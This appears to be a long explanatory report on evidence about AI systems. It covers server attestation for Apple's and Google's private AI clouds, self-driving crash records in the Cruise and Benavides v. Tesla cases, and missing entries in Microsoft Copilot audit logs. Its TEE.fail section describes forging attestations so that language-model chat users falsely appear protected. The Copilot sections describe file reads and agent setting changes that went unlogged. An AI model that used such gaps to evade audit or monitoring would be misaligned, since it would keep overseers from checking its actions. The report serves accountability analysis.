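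People can't check from their own computers whether Apple's servers contain genuine, unaltered parts. Apple takes high-resolution images of the components before sealing each server and checks the machines again when they reach the data centre, while an outside observer monitors the process. It also commissions a SOC 3 report, an audit report on a company's internal controls that can be shared publicly, as evidence that its procedures work.

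Apple uses its "provisioning system" to admit servers to the service and issue their certificates. Members of three separate Apple teams must take part each time, and every server must pass five checks. The accounting firm EY (2026) examined the controls over this system from May 2025 to April 2026 and concluded that they were effective. The phone trusts any server with a valid certificate and a listed build, so a failure in these controls could undermine the rest of the design.

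The audit does not cover what happens to the man's email once it reaches a server. Apple acknowledges on its page about the reports that EY gave no opinion on the performance or integrity of its AI services. EY also did not test physical security at the three outside companies that house some of the servers. According to a notice at the front of the report, readers other than Apple, its business customers and members of one of its research programmes "may not rely on" it. An ordinary iPhone owner can read the audit but has no claim against EY if it is wrong.

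### What a valid attestation proves

If the chip and its maker are trustworthy, a valid attestation proves that the machine is running the listed software, which a privacy policy can't do. The phone has this proof before it sends any user data.

But the listed software may have flaws. Meta built a comparable system to summarise WhatsApp messages in trusted execution environments. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) reports that the security firm examined the system before launch and found several vulnerabilities that compromised WhatsApp's privacy model, all of which Meta has since patched. Trail of Bits' *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2025) lists 28 issues, eight of them of high severity. One of the eight was that nothing guaranteed the attestation was fresh, so it might not have described the server's current state.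 The firm warned more broadly that "every unmeasured input and missing validation can become a vulnerability". For example, if a setting affects what a program does but the hash does not cover it, two servers can have matching hashes and behave differently.

An attestation also doesn't prove that software behaves as its maker describes. If a build stored a short summary of every email among its performance statistics, the hashes would still match the log and every attestation would still be valid. Only someone who studied the build would discover the problem. An attestation doesn't show whether the man's summary is accurate, either.

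The proof also can't rule out copies made before the data reached the server. The doctor's email provider has a copy, and any app on the phone with access to his mail may have one too. If the data is a photo taken with smart glasses, the glasses and the connected phone may each have kept a copy.

Apple's service also now does more than answer single questions. ConductAtlas, which tracks changes to companies' published documents, recorded a revised contents list for Apple's guide to Private Cloud Compute. The list includes entries for an agent that coordinates the use of tools across several servers and another that carries limited information from one request to the next. Servers now check one another's attestations on behalf of the user's device. The attestations identify the agent's software but not which tools it used.

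The same contents list mentions a feature that describes recordings from home security cameras. The camera owner's devices receive the attestation for the server that runs this feature, but a visitor filmed at the door receives none, even though the description is about her.

### Google's cloud and Nvidia's chips

Until June 2026, Private Cloud Compute ran only on servers with Apple's own chips. That month, Apple announced in *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* that it was also running new, more demanding features in Google's cloud, on machines with Nvidia graphics processors. Stan (2026) reported in *Apple rebuilds Siri on Google AI and Nvidia chips at WWDC* that the rebuilt Siri uses a custom model there, based on Google's Gemini technology.

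On Apple's own servers, the user has to trust Apple for the chip, the software and the certificates. In Google's cloud, he also depends on other companies:

- **Intel** makes the main processors, whose TDX technology isolates a program from the rest of the machine.
- **Nvidia** makes the processors that run the model and supplies the technology that protects data on them.
- **Google** supplies the Titan security chip, runs the data centre and has physical custody of the machines.

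Apple says it keeps complete control of the software, and its devices will trust only builds it has approved. Google should therefore be unable to replace the software without phones detecting the change. Converge Digest's *Apple Extends Private Cloud Compute Beyond Apple Data Centers* (2026) concludes that the expansion "does not transfer trust to Google Cloud". That seems right about control of the software but too strong about the whole system, because Google still supplies one of the security chips and decides who can enter the building.

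Apple tried to limit what any one of these companies could do. For components that an attacker could use to extract data, attestation must rely on at least two roots of trust from independent vendors. A root of trust is the hardware on which every later check depends. If the requirement works as Apple describes, someone who broke Intel's attestation would still have to get past another vendor's. To guard against supply-chain tampering, Apple also keeps a ledger of all the Google hardware in the service. Apple can add to this ledger but can't secretly rewrite it.

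*Powering the next era of Confidential AI* (Patil and Lagar-Cavilla, 2026), by two Google engineers, adds that the companies developed open-source software for the layer beneath Apple's programs, so that outsiders can inspect that too. This is useful because a protected program may still be exposed to weaknesses in the machine that hosts it. Apple's head of security engineering, Ivan Krstić, argued at an industry conference that month that isolating programs in hardware is not enough without public software, defences against attacks on particular users and checks on the supply chain. Nvidia's part of the system may be harder for outsiders to assess. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* describes a long effort to reverse-engineer it that was held back by a lack of public documentation.

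The new arrangement was unfinished when Apple announced it. The company said it would be "gradually ramping towards the complete set of protections" over the summer preview, but did not list the missing ones. It promised to publish all the software and to give researchers access to working servers through its reward programme, with details to follow later in the year. EY's most recent audit covered a period ending in April, before the announcement, and its report describes only servers with Apple chips.

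### Google's Private AI Compute

In November 2025, Google launched a similar service for features on its phones, *Private AI Compute*, which it described as a space that keeps a user's data "isolated and private to you". Google had hired the security firm NCC Group to review the design, and ten of the firm's consultants spent a total of 100 working days on the project.

*Private AI Compute in the Cloud* (Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues, 2025) describes an important difference between Google's system and Apple's. In effect, Google checked its own servers on the user's behalf. The phone encrypted the request with a Google key built into its software and did not compare the server's attestation with a public log. Google's key store decrypted the request only for a server that had permission from Borg Prime, the system that coordinates tasks across Google's network, and Borg Prime gave permission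 after checking the server's attestation.

Anderson and colleagues judged that this gave users a high level of protection against a rogue employee, who could not access the data by acting alone. The data could still reach outsiders if "Google, as a whole organization, decides to do so". They considered this unavoidable, because a company that designs the chips on which a model processes plain data can always build in a way to extract it. The known alternatives are to compute on encrypted data or divide the work among several providers so that none sees all of it. Both can handle simple tasks, but running a modern AI model with these methods takes millions to billions of times more computation. The same reasoning applies to Apple, which designs its own server chips.

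The reviewers did not examine the phone apps or the AMD-based platform that isolates some of Google's programs. They found several weaknesses, including one in the relay that under certain conditions might reveal which user had sent a request, though they rated it difficult to exploit. Google said it was working on the problems and that traffic from so many users made the relay weakness harder to exploit.

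Outsiders could check little at launch. Google published the hashes of its server programs in a public ledger before using them, so outsiders could tell that a program had changed but not what it did. Google listed outside inspection of the attestations and wider access to the programs as future plans. In its technical brief, Google relied on the outside audit and promised "deeper independent verifiability over time".

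Some of this arrived in September 2026, together with a plan for the service to keep information between tasks. Until then, the service had erased everything when a task ended. *Google plans to give Private AI Compute a memory that follows users* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Google intends to store the context of a user's earlier requests in an encrypted cloud database. Only the user's devices will hold the keys. When the AI system needs this context, a protected program on the server will decrypt it temporarily, answer the request, add anything new and encrypt it again.

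Google published a tamper-proof record of its server software and the results of an independent audit, and it says devices will be able to verify the software before sending personal data. Trail of Bits lists a review of Private AI Compute from the same month. These steps bring the service closer to Apple's design:

| Service | Who checks the server before the data is readable | What outsiders can examine |
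|---|---|---|
| Private Cloud Compute on Apple chips | The user's device, against a public log | Published builds, some source code, a simulated server |
| Private Cloud Compute in Google's cloud | The user's device, which accepts only software approved by Apple | Open-source host software; Apple promised its programs and access to working servers |
| Private AI Compute at launch | Google's own systems | Hashes of programs, a summary of an audit |
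| Private AI Compute with memory (planned) | The user's device | A public record of the software, a technical brief, the results of an audit |

Storing a memory of someone's past requests also makes attestation more important, because an attacker who breaks in later could steal it. Keeping the keys on the user's devices would make a stolen copy of the database useless by itself. But the server still has to decrypt the requests to use them, so the user depends on the server's software not to copy the decrypted data.

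In one of Google's examples of using the memory, a person views assembly instructions through smart glasses and returns to them later on a laptop. If such glasses also added conversations to the memory, it could contain what other people said near the wearer. The wearer would have the keys and the evidence about the server, but the people recorded would not.

### TEE.fail and physical custody

Both companies' designs depend on chips that protect their secret keys. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, October 2025) showed that someone with physical access to an Intel server could obtain its attestation keys using equipment costing less than $1,000. The servers were fully up to date, and Intel's own checks rated them as trusted. With those keys, the researchers could sign attestations for programs running without any protection.

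The weakness extended to AI processors. The researchers passed Nvidia's check by presenting another computer's attestation as their own, while running work outside the protection. One application they tested was a program for chatting with a language model, whose users could have received apparently valid proof that their conversations were protected while the operator read them. The researchers also extracted secret keys from a protected program on AMD's newest generation of server processors.

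Chuang and colleagues bought their equipment second-hand. Earlier work had estimated that such an attack would cost around $170,000, and companies that relied on these chips had argued that it was practical only in a well-equipped laboratory. SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys From Intel and AMD* explains that two other attacks, WireTap and Battering RAM, had appeared shortly before but affected only machines with an older type of memory.

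The tests covered Intel and AMD processors, so they are not evidence about Apple's own chips. They are relevant to the part of Private Cloud Compute that runs in Google's cloud, which uses the Intel and Nvidia technologies that the researchers defeated. Apple announced that part eight months later, along with its requirement for two independent roots of trust. A stolen Intel key alone should therefore not be enough to impersonate a server where that requirement applies, though this depends on how Apple and Google implemented the requirement.

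Intel and AMD both published advisories but maintain that their products are not meant to prevent attacks that require physical access. Intel has indicated that an update cannot fix the underlying weakness in current processors. Chuang and colleagues expect such attacks to remain possible for the foreseeable future.

The chip makers' position is reasonable for a hospital that rents servers from a large cloud company and mainly fears hackers, but it is much less helpful when people don't trust the operator. Some services accept a machine from anyone, anywhere, if it can produce a valid attestation. The researchers showed that a dishonest operator in BuilderNet, a network that helps process transactions on the Ethereum blockchain, could profit from other people's confidential transactions without being detected.

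After the disclosure, several services began checking that a machine is in a secure data centre, or accepting only particular processors known to be in one. These measures restore some of the value of an attestation, but users must trust whoever confirms the location and guards the building. Google does both for Private AI Compute and the new part of Private Cloud Compute. Apple's older servers are in its own data centres and in buildings run by Digital Realty, Equinix and NEXTDC, the three companies whose physical security EY did not test. Apple checks the security of those companies' buildings by reading the companies' own audit reports once a year.

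## Crash records from self-driving cars

A car's crash records can help show what its program did at a particular moment, which attestation does not show. Self-driving cars are probably recorded more closely than any other AI system that acts in public, partly because investigators wanted crash data long before any car could steer itself. A person hit by a car that was driving itself can expect a detailed record of the crash to exist, but the maker or operator usually holds it. In two American cases, other people had great difficulty getting to see the record.

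### What a car records

Most new cars have an event data recorder. It keeps the latest few seconds of readings in temporary memory, overwriting old ones, and saves them when it detects a crash. The saved record typically covers the five seconds before impact and includes the car's speed and the use of the brake and accelerator. Under the UN rules for these recorders, published on the EU's legal database EUR-Lex, the recorder must also note when a reading is missing because a sensor failed, so that an investigator can tell a broken sensor from one that detected nothing.

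Such readings may show that the brakes came on a second before the crash without showing whether a person or the software applied them. UN Regulation No. 157 addresses that question for automated lane-keeping systems, which drive the car in its lane while the person in the driver's seat stays ready to take over. The regulation came into force in January 2021, and the United Nations (2020) treaty record lists 57 parties to it, not including the United States.

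A car with such a system must have a data storage system for automated driving, which logs these events:

- The driver turns the system on.
- The driver turns it off, with a switch or by steering, braking or accelerating.
- The system asks the driver to take over, because of a planned event such as a motorway exit, an unexpected event, a failure, or a driver who is unavailable or has unfastened the seat belt.
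- The system reduces or ignores what the driver does with the controls.
- An emergency manoeuvre starts or ends.
- The system detects a collision, or something triggers the event data recorder.
- The car begins a "minimum risk manoeuvre", usually a controlled stop, because nobody has taken over.
- The system or the car has a severe failure.

A later amendment, which the regulation-tracking site GlobalAutoRegs describes, added events related to lane changes.

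Each entry gives the event, the date and time, and the reason if there is one. To find out who was driving, an investigator looks for the last handover before the crash. If the driver turned the system on at 14:02 and the log contains no switch-off before a collision at 14:09, the system was driving. The times only have to be accurate to within a second, so if a handover happened immediately before impact, it may be unclear whether the driver had time to react.

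The log does not have to include pictures or even the car's speed, so it cannot show whether the system saw a pedestrian. In 2022 the UN working party on automated vehicles agreed that the data could help settle liability but that this was not the primary goal, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

The UN has also been drafting a wider regulation on automated driving systems. *Regulatory preparation for ADS approval* (Chen and Hynd, 2025) contains technical advice on what the regulation's data storage system should record for monitoring safety and investigating incidents. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the co-chair of the responsible group reported in 2026 that guidance on data storage had moved into an annex of the draft, and that the group expected to resolve two remaining items before the June meetings. Sweden's representative asked whether the recording rules in Regulation No. 157 would change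 to match newer ones. If they do not, what a car records may depend on which regulation it was approved under.

The most detailed records are the ones companies keep for their own engineers. After a crash, a Tesla can send the company a "collision snapshot" that contains video, the event recorder's data and signals from the car's internal network (Electrek, 2025). Tesla can turn this into an augmented video, with markings that show what the software detected and the path it planned. Such a record can help show what the system sensed as well as what it did. Both of the American cases were disputes over access to such a record.

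### The Cruise crash in San Francisco

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in a Nissan hit a woman in San Francisco and knocked her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her too. According to Cruise, the taxi's software then misclassified the frontal collision as a side impact, and the car pulled forward about 20 feet, dragging her with it.

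Cruise had a 45-second video that showed the dragging. Over the following days, its staff played it, or tried to, in meetings with several regulators. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) later said it had seen only part of the accident, without the dragging, and that Cruise had not disclosed that the car moved forward after the first impact. The DMV suspended Cruise's permit to operate without drivers on 24 October. The engineer Dan Luu sets out these claims in his summary of the review that followed.

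General Motors and Cruise commissioned that review from the law firm Quinn Emanuel Urquhart & Sullivan and published all 195 pages in January 2024. The lawyers found that Cruise had intended to play the full video at each meeting but that connection problems sometimes prevented this. Fortune (2024) reported that nobody from Cruise said aloud that the car had dragged the woman, because the company preferred to let the "video speak for itself". The lawyers criticised this as a "passive, nontransparent approach". They also found that Cruise had shown journalists an incomplete video because it was fixated on shifting blame to the Nissan's driver.

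The lawyers were more favourable to the company on intent. ITS International's *Cruise says it 'fell woefully short' in aftermath of October 2023 collision* reports their conclusion that the evidence they had reviewed did not establish that Cruise's leaders or employees had sought to mislead regulators. Cruise's owner had chosen and paid the firm, which is a reason for caution, although a firm determined to please its client would probably have written a kinder report. Regulators had a problem whatever the intent, because an official watching a video that freezes cannot know what the remaining seconds contain. Somebody in the room could have told her in one sentence.

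In 2024 Cruise agreed to pay $112,500 to settle a case before the California Public Utilities Commission and $1.5 million to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator. That November, in an agreement with federal prosecutors, the company admitted to submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation and accepted a $500,000 fine. A bad internet connection does not easily explain why the written report left out the dragging. For a company of Cruise's size, losing its permit was a far heavier penalty than any of the fines.

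Cruise had to file that report under a 2021 NHTSA order that requires companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving or advanced driver assistance. An amendment that took effect in June 2025 gave companies five days instead of one to report the most serious crashes, and dropped some less serious driver-assistance crashes from the rule. The company writes the report itself. NHTSA can demand more data afterwards, but it has to know there is something to ask about. The order also let companies mark their description of a crash as confidential, so a person who looked up her own accident in the published data might find the description blank.

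### Benavides v. Tesla

On the evening of 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, using Autopilot, a driver-assistance system that controls steering and speed. He dropped his phone and looked down for it. At about 62 miles per hour, the car went past a stop sign and a flashing red light and hit a parked Chevrolet, as Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* recounts. Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing beside the Chevrolet. She died and he suffered severe injuries.

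Her family and Angulo sued Tesla, arguing among other things that Autopilot was defective. In May 2023 they began asking for the crash data and the augmented video. According to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (2025), Tesla said it had searched its servers and found video from the forward-facing camera and some diagnostic data, but no snapshot. Tesla's system normally indexes each snapshot by two identifiers, one for the car's Autopilot computer and one for the trip, and Tesla said it had searched by both and found nothing. It concluded that the car had never sent the snapshot. At a hearing in May 2024, Tesla told the court that it had already handed over all the log data it had.

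In fact the car had sent the snapshot immediately after the crash, and Tesla's servers had confirmed receiving it. The car then marked its own copy for deletion, which was standard practice. *Tesla said it didn’t have key data in a fatal crash*, by Thadani and Siddiqui, describes how the plaintiffs found this out.

About two months after the crash, a police investigator took two of the car's computers to a Tesla service centre for a meeting that one of Tesla's lawyers had arranged. A technician copied what he could onto a thumb drive and, according to the investigator, said the data was corrupted. The technician later testified that he had never switched on the Autopilot computer, which held the snapshot. Tesla withdrew that testimony after finding evidence that contradicted it. Switching on the computer could have started automatic updates that put the snapshot at risk.

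The computers remained with the Florida Highway Patrol until the plaintiffs recovered them in the summer of 2024. The plaintiffs asked a hacker known as greentheonly, who had spent years extracting data from damaged Teslas, to read them. He says Tesla suggested powering up the Autopilot computer to see what it held, which he strongly opposed. Instead, he opened a forensic copy of the computer's memory that October, five and a half years after the crash. Within minutes he found data marked for deletion, along with confirmation that Tesla had received the snapshot.

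The plaintiffs accused Tesla of a long and deliberate effort to hide the evidence. They said somebody at the company had tried to delete the snapshot from its servers, and that Tesla had persuaded the police not to ask for it. They also pointed out that Tesla had been producing augmented videos in two California cases. They asked the judge to rule in their favour without a trial, or at least to treat Autopilot's alleged defect as proven.

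Tesla admitted it had had the data from the start but called its failure to find it a reasonable mistake or, at worst, a negligent oversight. It said it had no reason to expect the "unconventional and untested" recovery methods that the plaintiffs' expert used. One of its lawyers, Joel Smith, later told Thadani and Siddiqui that the company had been "clumsy" and spoke of a "ridiculous perfect storm".

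In April 2025 Judge Beth Bloom largely accepted Tesla's account of its motives. She wrote that Tesla could have searched more thoroughly, but she did not find enough evidence that it had deliberately withheld the data or tried to destroy them. Three months before the trial, the plaintiffs also had everything they had asked for. She refused the severe penalties they wanted but ordered Tesla to pay their costs because of what she called its "negligent failure" to find and produce the evidence in time.

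The order does not fully explain how Tesla lost track of the record. A software engineer and manager on the Autopilot team testified that someone at Tesla had probably taken "affirmative action to delete" the copy in its central database. A deletion might explain why the searches failed, but not why anyone would delete the record of a fatal crash. The court's finding was about what the plaintiffs could prove had happened inside Tesla, and they could see only part of the company's records.

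### What the data did at the trial

Both sides relied on the snapshot in court. The augmented video made from it showed the car detecting a vehicle about 170 feet ahead and a pedestrian at about 116 feet, while planning a path through where the couple were standing. At 62 miles per hour, the car would have covered those distances in about 1.9 and 1.3 seconds.

Smith told the jurors that Tesla would "never think about hiding" such data, because the data proved that an attentive driver would have had time to react. The plaintiffs' lead lawyer, Brett Schreiber, used the same video to argue that the car had failed to warn McGee that the road was ending. An accurate record could show what the software had detected, but the jury still had to decide how a driver-assistance system should respond.

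In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% liable and McGee 67%. Tesla's share of the compensation was about $43 million. The jury also ordered Tesla to pay $200 million in punitive damages, which punish a defendant rather than repay a loss.

It is unclear how much the missing data contributed to that result. In its motion for a new trial, Tesla (2025) complained that the plaintiffs had called three witnesses solely to discuss its handling of the data. The plaintiffs had offered this evidence to support punitive damages, and the judge eventually ruled it irrelevant to those damages. But she refused to instruct the jury to disregard it, and let the plaintiffs argue in closing that it showed Tesla knew the car was defective. Tesla called the evidence inflammatory and said the plaintiffs' own experts had confirmed the data survived.

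Tesla fairly argues that losing a file in 2019 cannot have made a car defective before the crash. One of the plaintiffs' experts helped that argument by telling the press afterwards that she thought the jury had based the punitive damages on a cover-up. But her opinion doesn't show what the jurors discussed, and they also saw the video and heard a good deal of testimony about Autopilot's design. From the plaintiffs' side, it would be odd if a company could deny having a record for more than a year without the jury hearing about it.

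Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, writing that the evidence "more than supports" it, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama. On 9 July the attorneys general of those states and a coalition led by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) filed separate briefs supporting the company. The states asked the court to overturn the judgment or at least cut the punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages. In August the Chamber still listed the appeal as pending.

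### Who may read the records

Tesla's snapshot was detailed, and neither side disputed its accuracy. But the people who needed it could not use it for five and a half years because Tesla said it did not exist. Evidence must therefore be accessible as well as intact and complete. Even a perfect record fails as evidence if its holder decides who sees it or cannot find it when asked. The Cruise video failed in a similar way, although nobody had altered it.

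The law on access depends on the type of record. In the United States, the Driver Privacy Act of 2015 gives ownership of the data in an event data recorder to the car's owner or lessee. Other people generally need the owner's consent or a court's permission, with exceptions for federal safety investigations, emergency medical care and research. The law protects drivers from insurers and others reading their cars' recorders without asking, but it also means a pedestrian may have to go to court to read the recorder of the car that hit her.

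The act does not apply to the separate logs that companies keep on their servers. An injured bystander will usually have to sue and request those logs during the lawsuit, as the Benavides family did. That requires a lawyer, money for experts and some idea of what to ask for. A family that had never heard of a collision snapshot might have accepted the camera video and diagnostic data as the complete record.

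EU law requires event data recorders but allows authorities to use their data only for accident research and analysis, and the data must not identify the car or its owner. These limits protect privacy and still allow crash research, but they make the data of little help to an individual injured person. Germany's Road Traffic Act goes further for automated cars. It requires them to store the time and position whenever control passes between driver and system, and the car's owner must arrange for third parties to receive these data if they need them for a legal claim after an accident. A bystander with such a claim has a right to learn whether the driver or the system was in control, but not to see the car's camera footage.

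Public authorities can demand more than a bystander can, and their powers helped in both cases. California could suspend Cruise's permit when it decided the company had not been open. In Florida, the police kept the car's computers for five years, which left a copy of the snapshot outside Tesla's control. The confirmation on that copy was especially useful evidence because it showed both what the data contained and that Tesla had received them.

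Whenever a car sends its maker a crash record, it could also send a hash of the record to a regulator as a receipt. The hash would reveal nothing about the people involved, but the maker could no longer deny that the record had existed, and anyone who later obtained the record could check that it was the original. This would not give bystanders the right to see the record, and it would work only if the car's software sent the hash every time.

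Crash data has become harder to get without the manufacturer's help. Greentheonly told Thadani and Siddiqui that Tesla has tightened access to it, and that he would be unable to extract the snapshot if the same accident happened today.

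## Missing entries in Microsoft Copilot's audit logs

Tesla's crash data was complete but unavailable to the people who needed it. Organisations that use Microsoft 365 Copilot can open its log at any time, but in 2025 outsiders twice found that Copilot products were not recording events that Microsoft's documentation described as logged.

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an AI assistant built into Word, Outlook, Teams and Microsoft's other office programs. To answer a question, it can search and read any files, emails and chats that the user has permission to open.

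### What the log should contain

An audit log lets an organisation find out afterwards who did what on its systems. In 2023, US officials reviewed their logs, discovered that intruders had broken into Microsoft's email service, and alerted Microsoft, according to Cybersecurity Dive. The intruders had taken more than 60,000 emails from the State Department.

Suppose a sales manager leaves to join a competitor, and her old employer wants to know whether she read the confidential price list in her last week. The log should show whether she opened the file herself, but if she asked Copilot to summarise it instead, the employer has to look for a separate type of entry that records what Copilot did for her.

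According to Microsoft's documentation, the system automatically writes an audit log entry whenever somebody uses Copilot. The entry gives the user, the time and the program where the exchange took place. It should also list every file, email or other item that Copilot accessed to answer, with its name and location, any sensitivity label, and whether Copilot read, created or changed it.

The audit entry does not include the user's question. Bertram (2026), in *Troubleshoot Missing AI Prompts in Purview Activity Explorer*, explains that Microsoft handles the text separately and that investigators need a further permission to read it. So the entry could show that Copilot had read the price list for the manager, but not what she asked about it. Auditing is also off by default for some small-business licences, and a firm with one of these licences that never turned it on would have no entries.

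### File reads that left no trace

Zack Korman, the chief technology officer of the security company Pistachio, found a flaw in Copilot's audit logs by accident on 4 July 2025. While generating log entries to test a product his company was developing, he noticed that Copilot sometimes returned a file's contents while the log showed no access to the file. In Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You*, he writes that he could also make this happen deliberately, with any file.

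A dishonest employee could have used the flaw to read files undetected. People could also trigger it by accident, so ordinary use may have left gaps in the logs even at companies where no one exploited it.

The flaw removed the evidence that a user had read a file, but it did not let anyone read a file they lacked permission to open. Accounts differ slightly on how much was missing. Korman describes the log as empty, while Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (2025) describes an entry that lacked the file's name. If the second account is right, the employer would have seen that the manager used Copilot on her last Friday, but the entry would have looked much like one for a question that needed no files. The headline of heise online's *AI assistant* describes Copilot as having "falsified" the logs, which seems too strong because this was an omission, in the terms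 that Dai and colleagues use.

Korman reported the flaw to Microsoft immediately. On 7 July the company marked his report as "reproducing", meaning its staff were trying to confirm the problem. By 10 July Copilot's behaviour had already changed, and when he asked why, Microsoft updated the report's status without explaining. On 2 August it told him that a full fix would arrive on 17 August and that he could publish his findings from 18 August. It rated the flaw "important", which is lower than "critical". When Office 365 for IT Pros tested Copilot after the fix, the log entry listed the files Copilot had used.

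Korman later learned that Michael Bargury, chief technology officer of the security company Zenity, had disclosed the same problem a year earlier. According to heise online, he did so in a talk at the Black Hat security conference in August 2024. The gap had therefore existed for at least a year, and anyone who saw the talk could have known about it.

Microsoft's rating and fix leave little doubt that the flaw was real, but there is little evidence about its extent. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1218* cites only Korman's post. Korman believes the log was probably wrong at any organisation with Copilot licences, and says Microsoft gave him no reason to think otherwise. Neither he nor heise online reports anyone exploiting the flaw, but exploitation would be hard to find because investigators would normally rely on the log.

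### The argument over telling customers

Companies and researchers refer to security flaws by public CVE numbers, named after the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures programme. Korman asked when the flaw he had reported would get one. Microsoft replied that it assigns CVE numbers when customers need to act to stay protected. The fix would reach Copilot automatically, so customers had nothing to do.

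This contradicted Microsoft's own policy. In *Toward greater transparency* (2024), the company had promised to assign numbers to critical flaws in its cloud services whether or not customers had to do anything. When Korman pointed this out, Microsoft gave a different reason, that the flaw he had reported was only "important". He accepts that this fits the policy but thinks the policy is wrong. On 14 August Microsoft told him in a call that it did not plan to disclose the problem to customers, and he published his account the following week.

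Under the CVE rules that Microsoft quoted in 2024, a supplier should disclose a flaw and assign it a number if the flaw could cause significant harm, or if anyone other than the supplier needs to take action or assess a risk. Korman relies largely on the need to assess a risk. A hospital that relied on Microsoft's log to meet some of its obligations under HIPAA, the US health privacy law, would have to judge whether its past records were good enough, which it could not do without knowing about the gap. The rule is not binding, however, because "should" means "recommended" in the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026).

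Microsoft's original reason makes sense for many flaws, since a customer gains little from hearing about a hole that nobody has used and an automatic update has closed. But an update to a log repairs only future entries, and the old ones stay incomplete. If customers had known, an employer could have reopened an investigation that it had closed because the log showed no access, and a company in a lawsuit could have warned the court that its records might have gaps. The law firm Redgrave has pointed out that opposing lawyers may demand files that Copilot consulted, so a missing file name could also keep a relevant document out of a case.

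Disclosure also would not have burdened customers much. In 2024, Microsoft added a column to its public list of security updates so that customers who did not want to spend time on flaws that required no action could filter them out.

Microsoft had told customers about missing logs before. In September 2024, a bug in its internal monitoring software caused it to lose part of the security logs for several products. Business Insider reported that Microsoft sent customers a notice dating the problem to 2–19 September. Microsoft told Cybersecurity Dive that it had contacted everyone affected, though the security researcher Kevin Beaumont said he knew of two customers who had lost data and heard nothing. Customers who received the notice could tell which weeks of their logs were unreliable. Copilot customers who read Korman's post learned when the gap in Copilot's logs had ended, but only Microsoft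 could find out when it began.

### Unlogged changes in Copilot Studio

Organisations use Microsoft's Copilot Studio to build their own agents, such as one that answers employees' questions from internal documents. An agent's settings determine who can use it and whether it records conversations, so a security team needs to know when somebody changes them. Microsoft publishes a list of the administrative changes it logs. It says that it collects these records for every customer by default and that customers cannot turn this off.

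In late August 2025, researchers at the monitoring company Datadog were studying a different security problem when they noticed that some of the expected entries were not appearing. Datadog Security Labs' *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (2026) describes how they investigated. They created a new agent, changed its settings, shared it and published it. After 30 minutes the log contained only two types of entry, one for the creation of the agent and a general one for calls to Microsoft's software. They waited a full 24 hours, but nothing more appeared. Four kinds of event that Microsoft had documented were missing:

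- A change to how users sign in to the agent.
- A change to the agent's own logging, including its record of conversations.
- Sharing the agent with other users.
- Publishing a new version of the agent.

Datadog warned that someone with permission to edit an agent could have exposed its data to outsiders. The security team would have had no record of the changes or the conversations that followed. Other logs could show who used Copilot Studio in that period, but not which of these settings they changed.

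The gap lasted from at least 29 August to 25 September. Microsoft confirmed it, rated it "important" and fixed it by 5 October. Later that month, Datadog found that the log was recording all four events. Datadog had also reported a fifth event as missing, but Microsoft replied that the log was working as intended for this event and changed the documentation to match.

On 13 November Datadog told Microsoft that two of the four events had again failed to appear in its tests. In December Microsoft said it was working on another fix, due in mid-January. When Datadog tested again in January, one of the two events appeared some of the time. On 2 March 2026 Microsoft said its engineers could not reproduce the problem. Datadog published its report eight days later and said the log was still not recording the two events consistently.

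The two events that were logged unreliably were changes to sign-in and changes to the agent's own logging. These are probably the worst of the four to lose, because a sign-in entry could warn a security team that strangers could now use an agent, and a logging entry could warn it that another source of evidence had stopped.

Datadog and Microsoft may both have reported accurately what they saw. An intermittent fault may not appear in a given test, and a cloud service may behave differently in different customers' accounts. Other customers can't be sure which result applies to them unless they run the test themselves.

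### Testing a log against known actions

In one case the software never recorded the file's name, and in the other it never recorded the administrative change. Because nobody altered an existing entry, an investigator could have checked every entry in a tamper-evident log and found nothing wrong. An independent record might have revealed the gaps, but Microsoft runs Copilot, the file storage and the log.

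Korman and Datadog found the missing entries by using Copilot and then checking the audit logs for a record of what they had done. Customers can run this kind of test without Microsoft's permission because they can use Copilot and read their own logs.

Bertram recommends sending Copilot a harmless request that contains a phrase nobody else would type, and noting the time. The tester then has to wait, because Microsoft does not guarantee how soon an entry will appear in a search. It typically takes 60 to 90 minutes for core services such as email and file storage, and may take longer for others. Microsoft has also warned that very large searches of the log can time out and miss results, so the tester should search for one user over a short period. Without these precautions, the tester could mistake an entry that is late, or that the search missed, for one that does not exist.

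If the entry is still missing after a long wait and a careful search, the log is incomplete for at least that action. One well-documented failure disproves a claim that the log records everything, but it doesn't show why the entry is missing or how many earlier entries are missing too.

A successful test proves much less, because it shows only that the log recorded one action, performed in one way, in one account on one day. Datadog's tests succeeded in October and failed in November. The gap Korman reported affected only some requests, so someone who tried a single ordinary request could easily have seen a correct entry and stopped testing.

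Repeating the test helps detect random faults, but it takes many repetitions. If a log loses one entry in 20 at random, the chance that 20 test actions are all recorded is 0.95^20, or about 36%. A tester would need 59 actions to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one missing entry. Even that would offer little protection against an employee who knows which actions go unrecorded, because she would choose those.

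The tester also needs a list of what the log should contain. For Copilot Studio, that list is Microsoft's documentation, which Microsoft can revise, as it did for Datadog's fifth event. Microsoft also notes there that it does not log some channels, the places where people can talk to an agent. A missing entry from one of those channels would match the documentation, but the organisation would still have no record of the conversation.

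An organisation could automate the test to run daily. If the log stopped recording one of the tested actions altogether, the organisation would know to within about a day when the gap began, without waiting for Microsoft to disclose it. But the people whose information is in the files cannot run the test. A patient whose record Copilot has summarised has no account on the hospital's system, so she depends on the hospital to check that the log works.

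## A tamper-evident log for AI agents: the Agent Flight Recorder

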